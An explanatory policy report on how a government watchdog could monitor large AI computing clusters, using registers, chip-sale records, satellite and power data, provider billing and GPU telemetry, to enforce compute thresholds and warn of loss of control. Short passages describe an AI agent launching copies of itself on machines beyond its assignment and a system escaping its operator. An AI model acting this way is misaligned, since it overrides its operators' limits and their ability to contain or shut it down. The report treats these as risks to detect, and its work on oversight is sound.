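# Monitoring large computing clusters for AI oversight: what a government watchdog could detect and how it would work

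## What compute monitoring is and why an agency is proposed

Compute monitoring means observing the hardware that runs artificial intelligence to learn who is using it, how much they use and for what kind of work. "Compute" means computing power or an amount of calculation. Data centre operators already monitor their own machines, mostly to send bills and catch faults. Some writers on AI governance want governments to monitor these machines too. One proposal is a public agency that would receive data from inside large data centres routinely, not only after a complaint or a court order. No government runs such an agency as of December 2026, though many of the parts it would need already exist inside cloud companies.

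### Inside a large AI data centre

A cluster is a group of accelerators connected closely enough to work on a single task. An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Manufacturers often mount eight accelerators in one server, and operators stack the servers in racks and connect them with very fast network links. The network matters as much as the chips because training a large model splits the calculation among thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange results at every step. For this reason, developers have mostly kept them in one place. The site also has storage, cooling equipment, a high-capacity grid connection and backup generators.

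Large computing clusters use a lot of electricity. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues calculated the demand of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers draw a little over 25 megawatts, before counting networking, storage and cooling. That was a big cluster in early 2024. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data parks. A gigawatt is about forty times the Amazon cluster's demand, though one park may hold many clusters.

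A workload, meaning any job that runs on a cluster, can involve five parties. A property company might own the building and lease floor space and power to a compute provider, such as Amazon Web Services, which installs servers and rents them out. A reseller buys some of that capacity in bulk and sells it to a developer, who trains or runs a model with it. A hospital or a programmer then sends requests to the finished model. The property company can see how much electricity is used but little else. The provider knows which chips the job uses, for how many hours and with how much network traffic, but it may know the reseller's name and not the developer's. The developer knows what the model is for.

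There are often fewer parties than this. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that some leading AI firms run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the largest providers. They argue that a company should not escape a rule on compute providers by calling its own use internal.

### Training, inference and the legal thresholds

Training is the computation that produces or changes a model. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. Engineers count both in floating-point operations, or FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word fragment) of training text. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives

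6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Inference takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token, or word fragment. The same model therefore uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and would have to produce about 45 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. Popular models do reach such volumes. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services estimate that inference made up 90% of its AI workload, and a Google estimate that inference accounted for 60% of the energy the company used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. But a single running copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips.

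The model in this example would fall between two compute thresholds, which are amounts of computation above which a legal duty applies. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts by default as posing systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. That figure comes from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

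An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, the 20,000-chip cluster would cross the European threshold in about two weeks and the Californian one in just under five months. Both thresholds count total operations, but a meter in a data centre measures a rate, so anyone checking compliance must also find out how long the job ran and whether part of it ran somewhere else. The revoked order separately required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

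### The argument for watching hardware

Hwang drew attention to compute as a point of control in 2018, but Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for it. They begin by observing that the makers of the most capable ("frontier") models have needed ever more compute. The amount used for notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. They then compare compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, and nobody can recall it once it is published. Accelerator chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them and look up their speed, and an owner can refuse to let someone use them. Only one customer can use a chip at a time.

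Oversight is also easier because few companies make or house these chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data centre GPU design, one Taiwanese company (TSMC) manufactured most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company (ASML) built the machines TSMC depended on. The paper also cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A government would therefore have needed to visit relatively few sites to learn about most frontier training.

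The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists, applies the same argument to international agreements. It describes compute as necessary, detectable, excludable, quantifiable and concentrated. It also acknowledges considerable limitations, including that developers can rent capacity in another country, which weakens any check that relies on tracing chip shipments.

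Proponents list most of the other weak points themselves. Better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for any given ability. Sastry and colleagues add that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread a training run over many distant sites. Some specialised models may also be dangerous even though they need little compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than people can. Its training took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The summary argues that even as algorithms improve, whoever has the most compute will still produce the most capable models at any given time, as long as extra compute keeps improving results. That seems right for frontier training, but it does little to address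 dangerous models that already exist, since running a copy takes so few chips.

### What the agency would look for

The agency would have three targets, and the physical argument does not support them equally.

It is most useful for finding unusual concentrations of servers. For example, a site might draw 30 megawatts day and night and have received thousands of accelerators, even though its owner describes it as ordinary web hosting and nobody has reported a cluster there. The mismatch might have an innocent explanation, and the agency's job would be to ask for it.

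A developer can also obtain compute through third parties. A company that is barred from buying advanced chips, or that a provider has turned away, might rent the same chips through a reseller abroad. The agency can see the hardware, which the provider has declared, but does not know who the real customer is. Business records will therefore help much more than counting chips.

The last target is AI agents acting on their own. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. For example, an agent assigned to repair software on a few machines might start copies of itself on machines nobody assigned to it. The OpenAI–Hugging Face cyber incident in 2026 made such worries less hypothetical. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026) treats the incident as a failure to contain AI agents. In a building with tens of thousands of accelerators, an agent running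 on a few dozen would barely change the power reading. No compute threshold would apply to it either, because the thresholds in force count the compute used for training.

### Why outside observation and company reports fall short

A government could try to do all this from outside, using satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales. Sastry and colleagues expect such methods to find most large data centres, though an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Learning what a data centre is used for is harder, because most large ones hold general-purpose computers, and a satellite image does not show whether these are training a model, answering customers' questions or storing photographs.

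The alternative to monitoring is to rely on reports from developers. These reports are valuable because, before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. But a company that reports on itself chooses what to include, and Heim and colleagues warn that developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures from the companies. None had an independent technical way to check that a figure was accurate, or that a company had disclosed every relevant training run.

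The second gap is more serious because an auditor can re-examine a false number but has nothing to examine if the number was never reported. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research fails if a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored compute, so he wants third-party auditors to verify company reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a detailed logging scheme for this purpose but judge its basic form not robust enough to verify a slowdown.

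An agency with access to the computing infrastructure could check a developer's account against a second source. Providers already record chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout, power draw and traffic. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably use records like these to tell large-scale training from inference and estimate how much compute each job used, without reading the customer's code or data. Internet traffic is one clue, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the outside world, while a training cluster mostly reads from nearby storage. The records would not show what data went into a model or whether its developer had run a particular safety test.

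This monitoring could work without an agency that has standing access. Heim and colleagues would in many cases have providers keep the records and hand them over only when existing law required it, with routine reporting for cases such as very large training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar arrangement, in which a developer notifies a public body before a large run and the provider confirms the notice before granting access to the machines. The main reason to give an agency standing access is that the provider and the developer are often the same company or close commercial partners, so the provider's account is not an independent check on the developer's.

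The main reason to limit the agency's access is the sensitive information it would accumulate. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with detailed knowledge of every frontier project would be an exceptional target for spies, and that even staff moving between the regulator and competing firms could carry valuable secrets. They also worry about personal privacy and officials abusing their power, and would exempt small-scale computing. How much access is worth these risks depends a good deal on the agency's purpose.

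### Three aims that need different evidence

Proposals for compute monitoring often fail to distinguish between three purposes. The first is enforcing domestic rules such as the thresholds above. The agency mostly deals with companies that have a registered address and something to lose. It has to show that a specific legal person broke a specific rule, with evidence good enough for a fine or a court. It can usually take its time, and it can ask questions when a reading looks odd. Ordinary provider records can supply much of the evidence, and Ansari rates their use as deployable now.

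Verifying an agreement between states is much harder. Each government would have a reason to cheat and would expect the other to cheat too, so evidence from the country being inspected is worth little unless it convinces its rival. The rival would want assurance that no undeclared sites exist and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring instruments, while the host country would want to reveal nothing else. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes adapting anti-money-laundering practice to monitor key points in AI infrastructure for signs of hidden data centres or training runs.

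Ansari finds that the tools such a treaty most needs, like meters inside the chips, are also the least mature. Among the experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board brief, the most optimistic thought hardware of this kind would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let them switch back on.

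The third aim is early warning of loss of control, where speed matters more than proof. If an AI system escapes its operator, officials need to know within hours, or perhaps minutes, which machines it is running on. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could stop such a system by cutting its electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. The five obstacles they identify include physically locating the system and backup power, which kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

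An agency with live data from inside the building might help with the first obstacle but not with the second. It could also accept weaker evidence than a court would, as long as an alert led to a phone call and not straight to a shutdown. With thousands of clusters to watch, even a small false-alarm rate (the share of innocent cases wrongly flagged) would make automatic shutdowns intolerable.

### The nearest existing system

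China comes closest to having a standing state monitor. In September 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power. A news report by 林 (2026), *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (roughly "China achieves integrated monitoring of computing power"), describes a platform that connects systems in all 31 provincial-level regions, up from ten in August 2025. The platform tracks the state of the country's computing in real time and has collected billions of monitoring records.

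Coverage may be less complete when measured by capacity than it appears on the map. In April, CGTN (2026) reported official figures showing that a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected about 72% of the country's computing capacity for AI. This platform may or may not be the same system.

The Chinese government built this platform for economic planning. 林 lists its purposes as finding idle capacity, placing new capacity better, and informing policy and industry regulation. Neither 林's article nor China Daily's account of the same announcement mentions compute thresholds, undeclared training runs or AI agents. The platform shows that a state can collect readings from computing facilities across a very large country, but the published descriptions give no evidence on whether such readings could identify any of the agency's three targets.

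The EU's AI Office receives notices from developers whose models are trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Neither body routinely receives data from inside data centres.

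## Finding unusual concentrations of servers

To find unusual concentrations of servers, the agency would compare the computing capacity an operator has declared for each site with its own estimate, based on evidence the operator does not control, such as satellite images, chip shipments and the size of the electricity supply. A site would count as abnormal if the estimate exceeded the declared capacity by more than the estimate's likely error. An unreported 30-megawatt site would therefore be abnormal, even though a declared one-gigawatt site would be normal.

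### The register and the chip count

The declared numbers would come from a register of clusters, which would show the agency each known site and its capacity. Each site's operator would enter the owner, the location, the type and number of accelerators, the network connecting them and the maximum power supply, and would update the entry after installing more accelerators.

A register would omit sites whose operators don't report, and Europe's experience suggests there could be so many of these that a missing entry would hardly be suspicious. The EU requires data centres to report their energy use. The Green Web Foundation's *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* puts participation in the first round at about 36%, with roughly one in six data centres reporting in Ireland and none in Czechia. The foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, knew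 of no consequences for failing to report.

The agency can check the register against chip sales. Manufacturers know how many accelerators they sold and to whom, and customs officers record what crosses the border. If these records show more accelerators than have been declared, somebody has to explain the difference. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the warning sign as a surge of imports into a region far beyond what its declared facilities need. It suggests copying Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks the buyers of defence equipment before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

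The count goes wrong when chips change hands after delivery, when a country makes its own, or when an operator relies on older stock. Public figures are also too coarse to reveal a single site. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of 15 million H100-equivalents, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales numbers are often unavailable. An H100-equivalent is the amount of any chip that matches the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. A hidden site with 70,000 H100-equivalents would be less than half a percent of that total. An agency with the manufacturers' sales ledgers could make a much more accurate count.

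Location checks would track chips after they are sold. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends a challenge over the internet, the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. This can show that a chip sold to one country has not moved to a distant one, but it usually cannot identify the building the chip is in. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key. A disconnected chip cannot reply, though it would be suspicious if all of a customer's 5,000 chips stopped replying. Wasil and colleagues note that location tracking needs the cooperation of chip makers, and that how well some hardware methods work in practice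 is still unknown.

### Money and insiders

Large AI sites are expensive enough to leave a financial trail. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organisation tracks data centres, uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking. A 100-megawatt site would therefore cost nearly $4 billion. Banks could report large purchases of accelerators, as they already report suspicious transactions, and the agency could match these reports with customs data. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and more than $100 million in seized proceeds.

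Financial records usually show the buyer and the amount, but only sometimes the location. Shell companies can obscure the buyer, and the largest cloud companies spend so much that one more site might not stand out in their accounts. The buyer may also not be the user, which is the difficulty with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

Employees, contractors and neighbours may know things that purchase records don't show, such as what a building is for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. After Merrill Lynch settled a case for $415 million in 2016, three whistleblowers received $83 million. But a watchdog can't count on getting tips, and a secretive operator can limit how many people know. Wasil and colleagues suggest interviewing staff regularly, in case an operator tries to stop them from making contact.

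### Electricity, heat and satellite images

Electricity records can reveal a site before it opens. A developer has to ask the grid company for a connection, and in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel backup generators or gas turbines. The permit lists the number and size of the generators, and often the planned buildings and the owner. The agency could estimate the site's maximum power in megawatts from these documents.

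The estimate may be too high if the developer later scales back, or too low if the generators cover only part of the load. Epoch AI finds such partial coverage increasingly common at the largest sites. Some local governments do not put permits online. A site with its own power station may have no grid connection for a while. Wasil and colleagues think coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

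Satellite images show what the developer actually built. Epoch AI looks for three features together: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. It then estimates the power of the computing equipment from the cooling, because nearly all the electricity that servers consume turns into heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products gives the capacity of each unit, and then

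computing power draw = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. From this, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow stated in a permit.

Images can also show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia building by building. Analysts judged one building operational in May 2026 because cars were parked outside and coloured streaks over its cooling fans suggested that the blades were turning. Cooling capacity distinguished two zones that appeared to house AI chips from a third that did not. Infrared images can also help because heat is hard to mask, even when a building's exterior reveals little.

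The method sometimes fails. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of accelerators but has no obvious external fans. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The results depend heavily on the analyst's skill at reading images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read them, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately. An agency would probably have to train its own analysts.

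### How accurate outside estimates are

Epoch AI covers 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. It estimates that they held 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The rest is missing partly because Epoch AI prioritises large sites and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024. Many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute, and Epoch AI expects to miss some obscure sites altogether.

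Its size estimates are better than its coverage. Where analysts had another figure for comparison, the cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. They had tuned the model on some of the same data, however, so that range probably overstates its accuracy. A further analysis suggested that 80% of estimates of computing power draw fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two, though Epoch AI has not seen any that large. Combining sources helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

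An agency could use the 1.4 figure to choose its trigger. If it visited every site whose estimated power was more than 1.4 times the declared power, about one honest site in ten would get a visit, assuming errors are equally likely in both directions. Raising the trigger to twice the declared power would reduce that to roughly one in 250, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale. But the higher trigger would miss most moderate cheating. If an operator had 50% more capacity than it declared, the lower trigger would flag the site about 60% of the time and the higher one about 14%.

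Real cheating would probably be harder to detect than Epoch AI's comparisons suggest, because the companies in them had no evident reason to disguise their sites. With completely undeclared sites, the difficulty is instead finding them, since almost any credible estimate of their size would justify an inquiry.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want US intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of finding unusual concentrations of servers abroad. They argue that instruments inside declared data centres are useful for an international agreement only if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared data centres. Governments might also want an agreement before those instruments are ready, and would then depend heavily on intelligence. Fist and colleagues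 would combine satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, human sources and an accounting of the chip supply chain. They compare this to how intelligence agencies track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

That division of labour seems sensible for a treaty. It would help a domestic regulator less, because the proposal concerns foreign competitors and because intelligence agencies may not want to reveal in court how they found a building.

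### A 100-megawatt site, worked through

Suppose the agency finds an unregistered site that draws 100 megawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each accelerator and its share of the other equipment, the site holds

100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000 accelerators.

If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the whole site performs about 2.9 × 10^19. Reaching the Californian threshold then takes

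10^26 ÷ (2.9 × 10^19) ≈ 3.5 million seconds, or about 40 days.

Both inputs describe the H100, which is no longer new. An H100 server draws 1.275 kilowatts per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for the other computing equipment, which gives 1.45 kilowatts. That is close to the figure above, but it leaves out cooling and electrical losses. To estimate a whole site's peak demand, Epoch AI multiplies by another 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. If the 100 megawatts was measured at the site's boundary, it can supply only 49,000 to 57,000 H100s.

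But newer chips provide more computing power per megawatt. Nvidia's B200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of servers and networking, so 100 megawatts of computing equipment supports around 48,000 of them. Each is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the site is equivalent to 120,000 H100s. The ratio is similar at Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, which has 946 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s. Horinger has 170 megawatts but the equivalent of only 81,000 H100s, because its Huawei chips do less work per watt.

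The 4 × 10^14 figure assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast. The last row of the table assumes that a developer gets the full speedup.

| What the 100 MW represents | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100s, computing equipment only | 71,000 | 40 |
| H100s, whole site including cooling | 49,000–57,000 | 50–59 |
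| Computing equipment like Horinger's | 48,000 | 61 |
| Computing equipment like Colossus 2's | 118,000 | 25 |
| Like Colossus 2's, with 8-bit training | 118,000 | 12 |

The answer varies fivefold even before accounting for error in the power estimate. If that estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the original 40 days becomes a range of 29 to 57. The agency could reasonably conclude that a site like this could cross the threshold within about two months, which is reason enough to ask what it is for. The agency could not conclude that anyone had crossed the threshold, because the machines might be serving customers instead.

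### What energy reports would add

The agency could start its register from existing reports. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report every year. They give each site's owner, location, opening date and installed power, and the energy consumed by the whole site and by its computing equipment. They also report floor area, water use, storage capacity and the volume of data going in and out. Member states can see the entries for sites on their territory, the European Commission can see all entries, and the public can see only national and EU totals.

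None of the fields counts accelerators. The closest is a performance score for servers, but operators can estimate it from the central processor's part number, so it may reveal little about the accelerators beside it. The reports also arrive late, because each covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 May. A site that opened in January would not have to report until more than 16 months later. By then, the 100-megawatt site in the example could have performed about twelve times 10^26 FLOP. More information on individual sites may become public soon, since The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the first sustainability labels for individual data centres in 2027.

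Several US bills would create similar duties. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, introduced in June 2026, would require AI sites above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency each year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), an operator could face a penalty if its report was six months overdue, but the bill does not specify the amount or provide extra funding. Another bill in Congress would require sites with a peak demand of at least 25 megawatts to report to state governments each year.

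The Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in late October, has the strongest penalties. Operators would disclose their ownership and energy use to the Energy Information Administration, and could pay fines of up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). The ownership field might be as useful to the agency as the energy figure, and the fine might be too, given Europe's 36%.

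Even an accurate energy figure leaves out most of what the agency wants to know. It does not identify the chips, which affect how much compute a site gets from its power. Horinger, for example, has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute. Nor does the figure show whether fast links join the accelerators into one cluster, or who rents them. Frequent power readings can sometimes help identify a workload, but a yearly total hides short-term changes in power use. The total also understates what a site could do at full power, because average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

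### Choosing a size limit

The EU and US drafters chose their limits of 500 kilowatts and 50 megawatts with electricity and water in mind, and neither suits the agency very well. A 500-kilowatt site has room for about 360 H100s, which would need 22 years to perform 10^26 operations. Registering every site that size would fill the agency's files with data centers run by hospitals and banks. But a site just under 50 megawatts with chips like those at Colossus 2 could reach 10^26 in about 50 days and the European threshold of 10^25 in five days. For finding single-site training runs, a limit nearer 10 megawatts looks more defensible at present, because even with the newest chips, a site that size would need about eight months to reach 10^26.

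Any such limit will quickly become outdated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. If both trends continue, compute per megawatt will double in about two years. Colossus 2 could already perform 10^26 operations in under three days.

Better algorithms add to the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the compute needed for a given capability each year. With the hardware trend included, a capability that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need about 35 megawatts next year and 12 the year after.

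How the agency should adjust the limit depends on what it is trying to catch. If it wants to follow the most capable models, it can raise the limit as the largest sites grow. If it is worried about a particular dangerous ability, it has to keep lowering the limit, and each time it will have more sites to watch. A limit fixed by statute would soon be wrong for either purpose, so a legislature would do better to set the purpose and have the agency revise the limit every year.

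Developers can also spread one training run over many smaller sites, though this is less efficient. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose detecting this by combining know-your-customer checks, workload monitoring and on-chip mechanisms. They stress that cloud providers would need to share information, since each may see only its own part of the job, and they judged that work on these measures was moving too slowly. They also suggest focusing export controls more on memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers. Ansari discusses restrictions on networking as another proposed countermeasure.

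The register's rules could help an agency notice servers spread across several sites. The EU has operators file a separate report for each physical location, which makes it easy to overlook several modest sites under common control. The 50-megawatt US bill instead counts a "connected group" of facilities together. An agency could go further and add up everything that one owner or customer controls, wherever the buildings are, but only if it knew who the real owners and customers were.

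Researchers disagree about how much time these measures would gain. Ansari cites Mueller, who regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. Ansari takes the objection seriously and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if spread-out training keeps scaling. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic about using compute to control AI. Spreading out a run does not reduce the compute it needs, and they expect the companies with the most accelerators to stay ahead. Records of chip sales and ownership would therefore keep much of their value even if individual buildings became harder to identify.

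## Recognising AI training from provider records and chip readings

Once the agency knows that a cluster exists, it has to learn what the cluster is doing. Compute providers already keep billing and maintenance records, which are good for estimating how much compute a customer has used. Accelerators also continuously report their own power draw, temperature and activity, and tests in 2026 showed that these readings can usually reveal whether a chip is training a model.

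### What providers already record

To find out what records providers hold, Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small companies and conducted six interviews with commercial providers. The table summarises their findings.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
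| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server readings | Accelerator activity, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify because the provider creates them. A customer might give a false name, but it can't use 10,000 accelerators while the provider believes it has rented out 100.

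Heim and colleagues would start with the size of the order. In 2024, a customer who rented tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run, and few customers placed such orders. The length of the rental then shows whether there was time to finish a large run. For the remaining customers, the provider would look at how the machines behave. During large-scale training, accelerators work at a fairly constant rate, and servers exchange data in regular patterns that reflect how the developer has divided up the calculation.

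To recognise AI training routinely, a provider could run known workloads on each of its large configurations and save the readings. It could then write simple rules or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases. Customers would declare what they planned to run, and the provider would compare each declaration with the classifier's result. Staff would follow up when the result was uncertain.

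In a promising early study, researchers used data from more than 3,000 workloads on an MIT system to tell AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would hold in a commercial data centre. The researchers ran most of the workloads themselves, on few hardware configurations and probably with more uniform software than real customers use. Even a 5% error rate might be too high, since a provider could report innocent customers to a regulator.

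### Calculating how much compute a customer used

The same records give an estimate of the total:

compute = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on useful work. This is usually lower than the "utilisation" percentage in the chip's own readings, which measures only the share of time the chip was running something.

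Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.18 million seconds. Each has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it, which is 4 × 10^14. The total is

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. The customer would have passed the EU threshold on day 29.

The provider knows three of the four numbers from its invoices and the chip's data sheet, but has to measure or assume the utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, puts typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. With that range, the estimate in the example runs from 1.04 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and the lowest figure is only 4% above the EU threshold.

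The provider can be more certain that this customer stayed below the Californian threshold of 10^26 operations, and needs only the invoice to establish it. Chips running at their full 16-bit speed for all 60 days would perform only 5.2 × 10^25 operations. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, so the customer could just reach 10^26 if no chip ever had to wait for data, but that doesn't happen in practice.

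Direct measurements can replace the assumed utilisation. Accelerators have internal counters for the instructions they execute, and a provider can also measure how much data moves through their memory. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Erben and colleagues recommend this hardware-based method for regulation, partly because developers would not have to disclose how they train their models. The main alternative is a rule of thumb that counts six operations per parameter for each training token. Where researchers have tried both methods, the results differed by at most a factor of two. The methods agree closely enough to distinguish a run of 10^24 operations from one of 10^26, but not to settle cases close to a threshold. Halving the estimate in this example would leave the customer only just above the EU threshold. For large clusters, Erben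 and colleagues would accept averages instead of a log for every chip, because with 100,000 accelerators some piece of hardware fails about every half hour.

The provider's figure is also an upper limit on how much of its computation went into any single model. The customer might have trained twenty small models, or trained nothing and spent the 60 days answering users' questions. Erben and colleagues would exclude abandoned experiments from the legal total, but the provider's meter counts them. The figure can also be too low, because a customer can do part of a run with another company, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. If the customer had left after 20 days, the total would have been only 7 × 10^24, but the rate would have shown that the customer could cross the EU threshold within a month.

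### Why training leaves a physical trace

To know which of these the customer did, the provider has to tell training from inference, preferably without reading any code. This is possible because training involves extra physical work. In inference, data passes through the model once for each token, which is called a forward pass. Training starts with the same forward pass, then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass needs about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference and uses about three times as much energy.

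A developer can encrypt its code and data, but the chips still have to do the training computation and hold intermediate results in memory until the backward pass uses them. The chips also exchange results with each other at every step, thousands of times in a run.

The threefold difference is of limited use because a power meter doesn't measure how many tokens a server processes. A busy inference server can draw as much power as a training server by processing more text. Simple measures of how a chip is being used have the same weakness. In one test on an H100, researchers measured 286 non-training configurations chosen as difficult cases, and 35% had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the normal range for training. The pattern of readings over time is more informative than a single reading.

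### A test with 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who also ran the H100 comparison, carried out the most thorough public test of this idea in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Every second, they recorded nine standard readings that recent Nvidia chips provide without slowing the customer's work: processor activity, memory activity, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and from the host computer.

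The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The paper reports 162 distinct workloads, although its table adds up to 149. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were something else, such as scientific simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. The researchers tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as other kinds of work.

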